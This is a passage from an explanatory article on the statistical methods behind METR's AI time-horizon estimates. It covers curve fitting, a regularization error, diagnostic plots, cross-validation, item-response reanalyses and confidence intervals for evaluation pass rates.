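How surprising the zero is depends on whether repeated runs at the same task count as separate observations. In the middle of the two- to four-hour range, the curve predicts about 26% success. If all 48 or so runs at the six tasks were independent, the chance of no passes would be roughly one in two million. If the system either always passes or always fails a given task, there are only six observations, and the chance is about one in six. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs at a task mostly agree, so the true chance is closer to one in six. Most of the six tasks were also cybersecurity contests, which may all have tested the same weakness. The critique's author suspects that Anthropic had avoided training its systems on hacking, but offers no direct evidence.

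The critique also makes two broader complaints. First, METR's original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that included the leading systems' horizons during 2025. Solving one or two more of them could raise a horizon noticeably, and because METR had published descriptions of the tasks, a developer could train for them, even unintentionally. Second, the method itself might produce the steady exponential rise in horizons. The author recovered much the same trend using only each system's overall accuracy and a fixed slope of 0.7, ignoring which tasks the system had passed.

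In reply to the complaint about the trend, a METR employee, speaking personally, replaced the logistic curve with a straight line against the logarithm of task length. Some of the fits were very bad, but the horizons still rose exponentially. Another reader estimated the success rate at each length from nearby tasks only, and kept every length at which 50% was plausible. This gave a similar trend, but with wider intervals because it left out the tasks far from the horizon that a logistic curve also uses. A third reader explained why overall accuracy works so well for estimating the horizon. If task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, a system that passes 60% of the tasks must stop succeeding about 60% of the way along that scale, and almost any method will find that point. The critic largely accepted that the choice of curve did not create the trend.

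The complaint about the number of tasks is still valid. One of the original paper's authors replied that the limited number and range of tasks was near the top of his list of reasons why people overrate time horizons. A reader who disagreed with the theoretical objections also agreed that the fit for Claude 3.7 Sonnet breaks down beyond two hours. A twofold error is hard to see on a chart that runs from seconds to hours, but it matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to give this system a 90-minute job.

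METR later estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 60 minutes using its larger suite, with an interval of 32 to 106. The close agreement with the earlier estimate of 59 minutes is only limited evidence that they are accurate, because both used the same kind of curve and many of the same tasks. Estimates for other systems changed much more. GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the estimate for a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes most of these changes to the new mix of tasks and to random variation between runs.

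### How failures on easy tasks flatten the curve

A fit that maximises the log-likelihood gives most weight to the results that surprise it most. Each run has a cost, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the curve gave to what actually happened. For the system with a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 1, the costs before weighting are:

| Task length | Predicted success | Cost of a pass | Cost of a failure |
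|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.4% | 0.02 | 4.1 |
| 15 minutes | 80% | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 1 hour | 50% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 hours | 33% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 4 hours | 20% | 1.6 | 0.2 |

One failure on a one-minute task adds as large a penalty to the fit as ten failures on two-hour tasks. The failure may have been a trivial slip, such as an answer in the wrong format, but the fit still has to account for it, and the easiest way is to flatten the curve. The penalty for that failure would be 8.2 with a slope of 2, but only 2.2 with a slope of 0.5.

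An equally surprising success could pull the fit the other way, but the tasks in METR's suite are too short to produce one at this horizon. A pass would carry a penalty of 4.1 only on a 60-hour task, which is twice the length of the longest task. The imbalance grows as AI systems improve. For a system with a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 1, the penalty is 6.6 for failing a one-minute task and only about 1.3 for passing a 30-hour task.

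Flattening the curve then moves the horizon. If a strong system passes 70% of its runs on four-hour tasks, and the curve has to go through that point, it reaches 50% at about 6 hours with a slope of 2, about 9 hours with a slope of 1, and about 22 hours with a slope of 0.5. If there are hardly any tasks longer than four hours, the data provide little evidence against the flattest curve.

Barry demonstrated the effect on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon of any system METR had measured by 20 March 2026. He changed all its failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes. This improved some results and worsened none, yet METR's procedure then gave a 50% horizon of 9 hours, down from 12. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. These figures imply that the slope rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9.

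Discarding the easy failures would be wrong, because a system that sometimes fails a five-minute task is less dependable than one that never does. But when the curve has a single slope, those failures also affect its estimates for tasks of ten hours or more. Barry thinks the single slope also makes the 80% horizon too low, so readers who use it as a more cautious estimate get one that is biased in the opposite direction from the 50% horizon. Among the systems he examined, only Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell substantially, probably because it was closest to the end of the suite. Later systems with even longer horizons would be at least as exposed to this bias, unless METR adds longer tasks.

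The 12-hour time horizon alone doesn't show that Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very short tasks, or that few results constrain its fitted curve around 12 hours. Readers could see both if a chart plotted the model's observed success rates beside the curve.

### The regularization mistake

Until 3 March 2026, METR's own code was also flattening the curves. The program was supposed to maximise the log-likelihood, but it actually maximised this:

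C × log-likelihood − β²

The fit included regularization, an extra term that statisticians often add to stop estimates from running to extremes when data are scarce. Here it penalised steep curves by the square of their slope, so a slope of 2 was penalised four times as much as a slope of 1. The parameter C, which controls the strength of regularization, was set to 10. As a result, every fitted curve came out a little flatter than the results justified.

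The mistake's effect on the 50% horizon depended on the strength of the AI system. A strong system passes most tasks in the suite, so its curve reaches 50% near the long end, and flattening the curve moves that point to longer tasks. For a weak system, flattening moves the point to shorter tasks. For example, a curve that passes through 30% success at four minutes gives a 50% horizon of 1.7 minutes with a slope of 1, but 0.7 minutes with a slope of 0.5. The mistake therefore tended to make the strongest systems look better and the weakest look worse, which would also have made progress look slightly faster than it was. The mistake generally lowered the 80% horizons of all systems.

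Correcting it reduced the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. The change was smaller for the 50% horizons of earlier systems but larger for their 80% horizons. METR's program still includes the penalty term, but C has been increased to 100,000, which makes the penalty too small to matter.

Twenty percent is small compared with the published uncertainty. In January 2026 METR had estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. But the interval did not account for this kind of error, because every bootstrap refit included the same penalty.

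In an earlier check, in 2025, Kwa and colleagues varied the strength of the regularization and found that the overall trend hardly changed. The best systems then had horizons of up to about two hours, and the suite included longer tasks that constrained their fitted curves. The check did not cover systems with horizons near the end of the suite's range, where the regularization strength later mattered. METR logs the correction and its date on its results page, so readers can tell that the January figures predate it.

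### What a 50% success rate conceals

Even with a curve that fits perfectly, a user can't tell what will happen on a particular task, because repeated runs at the same task mostly agree. METR's results page gives an example from GPT-5, whose earlier horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

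"Always" here means in every run METR made. A system with a true success rate of 90% on a task would still pass eight out of eight runs 43% of the time, so success on some tasks in the first group may be less certain than it looks.

The split matters to anyone who can check an answer and try again. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of solving each task, five attempts would produce at least one success on 97% of tasks. In its actual results, extra attempts help mainly on the third of tasks that it solved only some of the time, and a user who keeps retrying might still fail on nearly a third of the tasks. For someone assessing danger, the tasks that GPT-5 always solved matter most. If a harmful task were among them, GPT-5 could do it reliably, and "50%" would badly understate the risk.

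Task length alone does not separate the three groups. Kwa and colleagues calculated the difference between each AI system's result on each task and the result its own curve predicted. These differences had an average correlation of 0.40 between pairs of systems, so tasks that are unexpectedly easy or hard for one system tend to be so for others. Part of the reason is what the researchers call messiness, which they measured by rating the longer tasks on 16 properties, such as whether a mistake is irreversible or whether the surroundings change while the system works. Each additional property lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points beyond what length would predict.

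Individual tasks can also move from one group to another between systems. Claude Opus 4.5 failed every run of a public task that involves working out a hidden mathematical function, while Opus 4.6 solved it in 83% of its runs. Barry shows that the success rate on a research task about training a small chatbot went from 0% to 100%. A rising horizon partly reflects jumps like these, which a smooth curve spreads over every task of similar length. A report could add one line giving the number of tasks near the horizon that a system always passed, never passed and sometimes passed, which would show readers whether a second attempt is likely to help.

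## How can a reader tell whether a fitted curve matches the results?

To find a misfit, a reader has to compare the fitted curve with the results at different task lengths. Comparing totals is the easiest check, but it is almost worthless. The invented system B from the first section passed 24 of its 48 runs, and the rates on its fitted curve also average 50%. This is no evidence for the curve, because fitting a logistic curve by maximum likelihood forces the two averages to match. *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* (Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a study of cockroaches in city apartments. On a bar graph of totals, a fitted model that gave every apartment the same chance of having roaches looked as good as one that used information about each apartment.

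### Observed rates in bins

Analysts pool tasks of similar length into bins and plot each bin's success rate over the curve. Plotting one point per task rarely helps, because repeated runs of a task mostly agree and the points cluster at 0% and 100%. Nguyen and Fithian use bins that each span a factor of four, so one bin holds tasks of roughly 2 to 8 minutes and the next holds tasks of 8 to 32 minutes. The plot can show where the curve is too high or too low over a wide range of lengths, but it hides any differences within a bin.

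The choice of bins can also make a misfit disappear. B passed half of its runs at 16 minutes and half at 64 minutes, where its curve gives 66% and 34%. Here are the same 48 runs in three different groupings:

| Bins (task lengths in minutes) | Observed rates | Average fitted rates | Largest residual (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1; 4; 16; 64; 256; 1,024 | 100%, 87.5%, 50%, 50%, 12.5%, 0% | 96.5%, 88%, 66%, 34%, 12%, 3.5% | 16 |
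| 1; 4 and 16; 64 and 256; 1,024 | 100%, 69%, 31%, 0% | 96.5%, 77%, 23%, 3.5% | 8 |
| 1 and 4; 16 and 64; 256 and 1,024 | 94%, 50%, 6% | 92%, 50%, 8% | 1.5 |

The curve looks nearly perfect with three bins because the residuals of −16 and +16 cancel inside the middle bin. If the bins are very narrow, however, each holds so few tasks that the points scatter widely around even a correct curve.

Binning causes bigger problems when the analyst fits the curve to the bin averages instead of the individual results. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* fits an exponential curve to bin averages from 50 problems. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the length at which the curve reaches 50% was 3.76 hours with five bins and 5.01 hours with eight. R² stayed above 0.98 with four, five or six bins and fell to between 0.85 and 0.89 with seven or eight. The method also drops any bin without a success,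 because the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the fit excludes some of the worst results. METR fits its curve to individual tasks, so changing the bins changes the plot but not the fitted curve.

Weather forecasters have the same problem when they check whether rain falls on 70% of the days to which they gave a 70% chance. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) illustrates it by plotting one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins. Säilynoja and colleagues recommend pool-adjacent-violators, a method that needs no choice of bins. Applied to time horizons, it would start with the observed success rate at each task length, in order of length. Wherever a longer task has a higher rate than a shorter one, the method replaces both rates with their average, repeating this until the rates never rise with length. If B had passed five of its eight runs at 64 minutes,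 the rates of 50% and 62.5% would both become 56%. The result is a staircase that a reader can compare with the curve. Its weakness is that it assumes success never rises with length, so the averaging would hide a group of long tasks that AI systems find easy.

The error bars on Nguyen and Fithian's binned points are probably too narrow, because they come from a standard formula that treats every run as independent, while the paper's own analysis shows that runs at the same task mostly agree. This is an inference from their method, and they do not make the point. If a bin held six runs at each task and the six always agreed, the correct bar would be about 2.4 times as wide. The formula also gives a bar of zero width when every run in a bin passes. A curve that misses a few such bars may still have the right shape.

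### Residual plots

A residual plot shows only the gaps between observed and fitted rates, with the fitted curve flattened to a horizontal line at zero. This makes small gaps easier to see, especially where the curve is steep. Any pattern in the points, like the arch in Anscombe's second data set, is a sign of misfit.

Residuals are harder to read when each run can only pass or fail. At any task length, a single run's residual can take only two values, so a plot of raw residuals shows two bands whether or not the curve is right. Analysts again need bins, or the staircase, to get readable points. These points also tend to scatter more in the middle of the curve than at its ends. For B, the typical variation is about 17 percentage points where the curve gives 66%, but only 6 or 7 where it gives 96.5%. Dividing each residual by its typical size puts them on a common scale.

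Residuals are most useful when plotted against something the fitted model left out. In the cockroach study, Säilynoja and colleagues plot them against the number of roaches in each apartment at the start. The simpler of two fitted models overestimated the chance of finding roaches where that number was very low. For a time horizon, a report could plot residuals by task family, by subject or by the messiness ratings that METR has already collected. A curve can pass through the middle of the results at every task length and still be far too high for cybersecurity and far too low for machine learning, which a plot of residuals against length alone would not show.

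### Overlaying other curves

A residual plot can show that a curve is wrong without showing how much the error matters. For that, an analyst can fit several reasonable curves to the same results and see how far the headline number moves. In the March 2026 post for METR, Barry did this for Claude Opus 4.6 with eleven alternatives to METR's own curve:

| Alternative | How it differs from METR's logistic curve |
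|---|---|
| Fixed slope | All AI systems share one slope |
| Reliability ceiling | Predicted success never exceeds 99.5% |
| Ceiling with correlated runs | As above, but runs at the same task tend to agree |
| Cauchy curve | Approaches 0% and 100% much more slowly |
| Weibull curve | Treats failure like a death in a survival study |
| Least-squares logistic | Minimises squared error, so surprising results have less influence |
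| Least-squares Cauchy | Combines the two changes |
| Local regression | Fits a line to nearby tasks only, and may rise with length |
| Monotone spline | A flexible smooth curve that never rises |
| Isotonic fit | The pool-adjacent-violators idea |
| Rolling average | Averages tasks within a factor of two in length |

Many of these reduce the influence of failures on very easy tasks, which flatten METR's curve. With the ceiling, for example, the curve always allows at least a 0.5% chance of failing, so a failure on a trivial task adds at most 5.3 to the log loss.

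METR's curve gave a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, near the top of the range across reasonable alternatives. The alternatives lowered that figure by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Figures elsewhere in Barry's post imply that fixing the slope alone lowered the 50% horizon to about 8.4 hours and raised the 80% horizon from about 70 minutes to about 95. The horizons of most other AI systems changed less.

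Overlaid curves show where the results constrain the answer and where the choice of formula does, but they can't show which curve is right. The range depends on which formulas the analyst thought to try, and Barry warns that he spent little time on each and may have set some up badly. All twelve curves also use the same figures for how long each task takes a human, so a mistake in those figures would shift the curves together. Barry is less certain about these figures than about any other part of the analysis.

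### Predicting held-out tasks

A sufficiently flexible curve can pass close to every observed point and still predict new results badly. Cross-validation tests for this by hiding some results, fitting the curve to the rest and scoring its predictions of the hidden results. For each AI system and task family, Barry refitted the curve without that system's runs on that family, then compared the system's predicted success on those tasks with its actual results. Hiding single tasks would have been too easy a test, since the curve could still be fitted to very similar tasks in the same family.

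Barry scored the curves by squared error and by log-likelihood, and the logistic curve with one slope shared by all systems did best on both. METR's curve, the Weibull curve, the reliability ceiling and local regression all came fairly close. Barry had at first only pulled the slopes towards their average, but the predictions kept improving the closer he pulled them. His explanation is that each system's results contain too little information about its slope, so estimating the slopes separately adds more noise than accuracy.

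This cross-validation result is stronger evidence than a curve that looks close to the plotted results, and it favours a curve that puts Opus 4.6's horizon nearer 8 hours than 12. But the test averages errors over the whole suite, and most tasks are far shorter than 8 hours. A curve could predict those tasks best and still be wrong near the strongest system's horizon. Cross-validation also can't test predictions beyond 30 hours, because the suite has no tasks longer than that to hold out.

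### Simulating results from the fitted model

If a fitted model is right, results simulated from it should look like the real ones. Bayesian statisticians test this with a posterior predictive check. They draw plausible values for the curve's parameters, simulate a complete set of passes and failures, repeat this many times, and compare the simulated sets with the real one. They can compare any feature of the data, including features that weren't used to fit the curve. The check is too lenient, however, because the same results are used to fit the curve and to test it. Säilynoja and colleagues recommend combining the check with cross-validation, especially for flexible models and small data sets.

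A fitted curve does not show how often repeated runs agree. If six independent runs each succeed with probability p, the chance that all six have the same result is p⁶ + (1 − p)⁶, which is 3% when p is 50%, 26% when p is 80%, 74% when p is 95% and 94% when p is 99%. Most combinations of task and AI system are either easy or hopeless, so even independent runs would often be unanimous. Using a calculation of this kind, Nguyen and Fithian expected 60% of sets of runs to be unanimous, but 83% were unanimous in METR's data.

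The surplus has at least two possible sources. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so the true probabilities are more extreme than the curve's. An AI system may also be unusually good or bad at a particular task. In both cases, the curve can still give the correct average rate, but the assumption that runs are independent doesn't hold. This affects how wide the intervals should be and how much information extra runs add. If the correlation between two runs at a task were 0.5, six runs would carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

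When the feature to check is a visual pattern rather than a number, readers need some protection against seeing patterns in noise. *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics* (Buja, Cook and colleagues, 2009) proposed a test modelled on a police line-up. A computer simulates 19 data sets from the fitted model, plots them in the same style as the real data, and places the real plot among them at random. Someone who has not seen the real plot then picks the one that looks most different. If the fitted model is right, that person has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot, which matches the usual 5% false-alarm rate. The evidence against the model is stronger if several viewers independently pick the real plot.

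The idea predates computer graphics. Buja and colleagues describe a 1954 study in which three assistants made an artificial photographic plate of about 2,700 invented galaxies to test a theory of how galaxies cluster. Simulation then meant looking up random numbers in printed tables.

A line-up can reveal a bend, an outlier or a change in spread without anyone specifying in advance what to look for. Each formal test is designed to detect one kind of fault but may also react to others. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (Li, Cook and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the residuals clearly curve and a test for uneven spread also rejects the fit. The paper compares such tests with people's choices in line-ups and concludes that the tests are too sensitive. With enough data, a test will reject a fitted model for a fault too small to matter. METR's data set has tens of thousands of runs,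 so a formal test would probably reject any simple curve, and that rejection would be little help in judging whether the curve is good enough.

Nobody seems to have published a line-up of time-horizon curves. Making one would require simulating runs that agree with each other about as often as real ones do. If the 19 artificial plots used independent runs, viewers might pick out the real plot because its points scatter more, even if the curve had the right shape.

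### Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis

Nguyen and Fithian used several of these checks together on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Their starting point was Barry's best predictor, the logistic curve with a shared slope. It sets

log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(t)

where t is the human time, α is the ability of one AI system, and β is the slope that all systems share. Each doubling of human time therefore adds the same amount of difficulty.

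Their first alternative drops that assumption by replacing log₂(t) with f(log₂(t)). Here f is a spline, a smooth curve built from short pieces, which can bend but never falls. All 26 systems share the same f. METR had earlier tried splines without beating the simpler curve, and Nguyen and Fithian think this was because METR fitted a separate one to each system. One system's results are too sparse to determine the curve's shape, but the results from all 26 are enough.

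Their second alternative is an item-response model like those that examiners use, so each task gets its own difficulty:

difficulty = f(log₂(t)) + family effect + task effect

The family effect accounts for a whole group of tasks being unusually hard or easy, and the task effect accounts for what is specific to one task. An extra parameter allows repeated runs to agree, which is needed to account for the 83% figure. Nguyen and Fithian obtain a success curve by averaging the predicted success over all the difficulties that a task of a given length might have.

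Both alternatives show the nearly flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes, which a straight line cannot show. The flat stretch depends on METR's tasks, though, and a different suite might have one in a different range or not at all.

#### Twelve scores and a Murphy diagram

To find out whether the extra flexibility helped, they divided the 79 task families into five groups, and predicted each group from a fit to the other four. They then judged the predictions by proper scoring rules. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities that they believe. The four rules were:

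- The log score, which is the same penalty for each run that METR's own fit uses.
- The Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, counted as 1 or 0. A failure after a prediction of 70% costs 0.49.
- An elementary score at 50%, which tests the 50% horizon directly. Every failure on a task shorter than the horizon costs 0.5, and so does every pass on a longer one.
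- An elementary score at 80%, where a failure on a task shorter than the 80% horizon costs 0.8 and a pass on a longer one costs 0.2. At a true success rate of 80%, the expected costs of being on either side are equal.

Nguyen and Fithian averaged the last two scores over nearby levels, 45–55% and 75–85%, because scores at a single level are noisy. They calculated each of the four scores with three sets of weights, for a total of 12 metrics. One set counts every task equally, another counts every family equally, and METR's square-root weights fall in between. Both alternatives had better average scores than the shared-slope curve on all 12 metrics, and the shared-slope curve beat METR's published method on 11.

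The new curves predict better on all twelve metrics, but this is weaker evidence than twelve independent results would be, because the metrics all use the same runs and differ partly in their weights. The gain comes mostly from AI systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For most individual systems the interval around the gain includes zero, so the evidence that the new curves predict better comes from pooling all 26.

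A Murphy diagram plots the elementary score at every level from 0% to 100%, with one line for each fitted model, and lower scores are better. If one line is lower everywhere, that model scores better under every proper scoring rule, because each such rule is a weighted mixture of elementary scores. The diagram therefore shows whether the comparison depends on the choice of rule. Here the shared-slope curve is worse at almost every level above 40%, but below that the choice of rule could matter.

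#### Two diagnostic plots

Nguyen and Fithian suggest that two plots should accompany any time-horizon chart. The first, a time-to-difficulty conversion plot, shows each task as a dot, with human time on the horizontal axis and estimated difficulty for AI systems on the vertical axis. A curve, f, runs through the dots. A dashed line shows the slope at which human time would account for half of the variation in difficulty. Human time is a good guide to difficulty where f is at least as steep as that line. Where f is flat, a longer horizon means little extra ability.

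The second, a conditional success plot, shows predicted success rate against release date, with a separate line for each of seven task lengths from 15 seconds to 16 hours. The lines for 4-minute and 15-minute tasks run close together, so a system whose horizon grows from 4 to 15 minutes has improved only a little at any length. Only a flexible fit can show this, because with the shared-slope curve the gap between two lines depends only on the ratio of their task lengths.

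Neither plot shows raw results. The conditional success plot shows fitted probabilities, and each dot in the conversion plot is an estimate that combines a task's results with the fitted model's prediction for a task of that length. This pulls the dots towards the curve and may make the relationship look tidier than it is. The binned plot is still necessary because it is the only one that can show that the results don't match any of the curves.

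### Typical tasks and randomly drawn tasks

Because tasks of equal length vary in difficulty, an 80% horizon can be defined in different ways. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, distinguishes two. The typical horizon is the task length at which an AI system has an 80% chance of passing a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of passing a randomly drawn task of that length.

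Suppose that a third of all ten-minute tasks are average, a third are easier, with eight times the average odds of success, and a third are harder, with one-eighth the average odds. A system with an 80% chance of passing the average tasks would pass about 97% of the easy ones and 33% of the hard ones, or 70% overall. Its pass rate is 47 points lower on the hard tasks than on the average ones, and it could be at most 20 points higher on the easy ones. An 80% chance on a typical task therefore means less than an 80% chance on a random one, so the marginal horizon is shorter. At 50% the gains and losses cancel, and the two definitions agree.

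Moss fitted an item-response model to METR's data. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model gave a typical 80% horizon of about 21 minutes and a marginal one of about 0.8 minutes. METR's first estimate had been about 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR's method measures roughly the typical horizon and overstates what users can expect by about a factor of ten.

A statistician who works with METR replied that the marginal definition is the right one, but that METR's curve is already close to it. METR fits its curve to all the runs at each length, including those on hard tasks, so the spread in difficulty makes the curve shallower. An item-response model removes that spread from the curve and has to add it back afterwards. The statistician had built a similar model, and its marginal 80% horizons for recent systems were about twice as long as METR's, not ten times shorter. He suspected that Moss had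 overestimated the spread by including tasks whose human times METR had only estimated. A one-hour task estimated at 15 minutes looks unusually hard for its length.

Moss then withdrew the claim that METR's method measures the typical horizon, but maintained that a marginal horizon requires explicit averaging over difficulties. He also said that estimates at 80% depend heavily on the assumptions that go into the fit. The definition of the horizon is now mostly settled, but its value is still in doubt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet should pass fewer than 80% of its runs on tasks of 1 to 15 minutes if its marginal horizon is 0.8 minutes, and more than 80% if METR's figure is right. Plotting the observed pass rate on those tasks as a single point, with an error bar that reflects its uncertainty, would help to decide between the two figures.

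### Does a better fit matter if the headline barely moves?

Much of this work leaves METR's main chart looking the same. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities from their item-response model to match METR's horizons as closely as possible, the two sets of values had an R² of 0.996. For the strongest AI systems, their three curves nearly coincide. Barry found that reasonable alternatives generally stay inside METR's wide intervals. Readers will reach the same conclusion from any of these curves about whether AI systems have improved quickly, or roughly which one is ahead.

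An R² of 0.996 is less exact than it sounds because the horizons range from minutes or less to many hours. If they typically differed from their average by three doublings, an R² that high would still allow typical errors of about 14% in individual horizons. The agreement between the three curves for the strongest systems is also limited evidence, because each curve uses the same slope for every system. It doesn't show the effect of giving each system its own slope, as METR does, and that effect accounts for the difference between about 8 hours and 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

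METR's horizons agree better with the item-response model's abilities than with the same model's horizons. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR may have been measuring general ability on its tasks and reporting it in minutes. The horizons still rank systems well, but if difficulty does not rise with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, the number of minutes is wrong for systems in that range.

How much the fit matters therefore depends on the claim. Doubling times are fairly reliable, but the 80% horizon can double with the choice of curve, which makes it risky to state that a system can do two-hour tasks four times out of five. The present stability may also not last. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the nearly straight relationship between human time and difficulty should continue for tasks longer than 30 hours, and a fit that assumes a straight line would not reveal where the relationship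 flattens or steepens. METR could easily include these checks in its headline result by reporting that reasonable curves put Opus 4.6's horizon anywhere from about 8 to 12 hours.

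## What does an error bar on a score cover, and what does it leave out?

The range of 8 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from the choice of curve. METR's published error bar instead measures how much the horizon would vary with a different but similar set of tasks and runs. Evaluators with few results often estimate even this variation badly. Even a well-computed bar leaves out the evaluators' own decisions about how to score a run, which tasks to include and how to set up the test, any of which can move a result further than the bar extends.

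### Intervals for a pass rate

The usual 95% interval for a pass rate is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂ × (1 − p̂) / n)

where p̂ is the observed rate and n is the number of runs. The square root is the standard error, roughly the typical gap between the observed rate and the true one. The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve, which averages of many independent results closely follow according to the central limit theorem (CLT). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended such intervals when question-and-answer scores for AI systems rarely had error bars at all.

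The formula fails when n is small or the rate is close to 0% or 100%, which is common in safety testing. Suppose an AI system produces no harmful outputs in 50 runs. The standard error is then zero, and the interval is 0% to 0%. But a system with a true rate of 2% would produce no harmful outputs in 50 runs 36% of the time. The bootstrap fails in the same way, because every resample also contains no harmful outputs.

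A Wilson interval avoids the problem by computing the standard error from each possible true rate p instead of from the observed rate. It includes p if the observed rate is within 1.96 of those standard errors. With no harmful outputs in 50 runs, that means every p for which

p ≤ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / 50)

which holds up to 7.1%. The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, includes p unless a result at least as far out as the observed one, on the same side, would have a probability below 2.5%. The chance of 50 clean runs is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which also falls to 2.5% at about 7.1%.

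| Harmful outputs in 50 runs | Normal approximation | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7.1% | 0% to 7.1% |
| 1 | −1.9% to 5.9% | 0.4% to 10.5% | 0.1% to 10.6% |
| 10 | 8.9% to 31.1% | 11.2% to 33.0% | 10.0% to 33.7% |
| 25 | 36.1% to 63.9% | 36.6% to 63.4% | 35.5% to 64.5% |

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested these methods on 80,000 simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions and known true pass rates. Even with 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%. Wilson intervals did well, and exact intervals were wider than necessary.

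A simple Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every true rate as equally likely, did as well as Wilson's interval. It had an advantage because the simulation drew the true rates from that same flat distribution. When Bowyer and colleagues tried other distributions, the Bayesian interval generally did no worse than the normal approximation. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items, based on separate simulations. The paper's accompanying software reports no statistics for evaluations with fewer than 15 items.

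Small samples therefore support only weak claims of safety. An evaluator needs about 370 runs with no harmful outputs to bring the upper end of the exact interval below 1%, and even that figure assumes the runs are independent.

### Repeated runs and related tasks

Ten tasks with eight runs each give 80 results, but runs at the same task tend to agree. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two runs at one task agree no more often than runs at different tasks, and 1 if they always agree. N runs, with m at each task, carry about as much information as

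N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent runs. If ρ is 0.7, the 80 runs are worth 80 / 5.9, or about 14. For an observed pass rate of 50%, the usual formula gives an interval of 39% to 61% when n is 80. With 14 effective runs it is about 23% to 77%. Even 80 runs at each of the ten tasks, 800 in total, would still be worth only about 14 independent ones.

Related questions have the same effect as repeated runs. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which extend the usual formula with a term for how much results in the same group vary together. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered error was 3.05 times the usual one. The ratio was 1.9 on MGSM, which contains the same mathematics questions in several languages, but only 1.1 on another reading test.

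Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, directly measured the effect of clustering using GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made from templates. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and scored a small language model on them. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The ordinary 95% interval was about 13.5 points wide in both cases, so it contained the true score in 99% of the draws from 100 templates but only 51% of the draws from ten.

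Clustered methods also need enough groups to estimate how much groups vary. Resampling whole templates raised coverage from 51% to only 85%. In a similar test on software tasks from a single code repository, intervals from resampling repositories never contained the true score, because there was only one repository to resample. Qiu instead estimates ρ from other data, such as earlier results on the same benchmark, and widens the ordinary interval by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1) × ρ). This restored coverage to 93–98% for scores based on average success, but not for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts.

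An evaluation with no failures especially needs an outside estimate of ρ, because ρ can't be estimated from results that are all the same. If the 50 clean runs were ten attempts at each of five harmful requests, and the outside estimate of ρ were 0.7, they would carry about as much information as seven independent runs. The Wilson upper limit would then rise from 7% to about 36%.

### The hierarchical bootstrap

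METR handles clustering with a hierarchical bootstrap. It resamples task families, then tasks within each chosen family, then runs within each chosen task, and refits the AI system's curve to each resulting sample.

The choice of what to resample can affect an error bar more than anything else. Suppose an AI system always passes five of ten unrelated tasks and always fails the other five, with eight runs per task. Resampling the runs within each task always gives 50%, so the interval has no width. Pooling all 80 runs and resampling them gives about 39% to 61%. Resampling the tasks first gives 20% to 80%. Only this last range reflects how much the score depends on which ten tasks the evaluator chose.

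A simpler version, the cluster bootstrap, resamples the groups and keeps every result inside each chosen group. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* describes the hierarchical version as more cautious because it also resamples within groups. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes a hierarchical bootstrap for AI systems that operate ordinary software, and warns that resampling only the runs "dramatically" understates uncertainty. Its procedure resamples within each application but doesn't resample the applications themselves, so its intervals apply to the chosen applications and not to software in general.

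METR's bootstrap resamples task families, so its intervals are wide. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, 4 hours 49 minutes, had an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the original paper's authors, who wrote METR's post on limitations, has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. But a bootstrap can only reuse tasks already in the suite, and nearly all of these involve software or research. According to the same post, horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter, which is far outside any interval the software tasks would produce.

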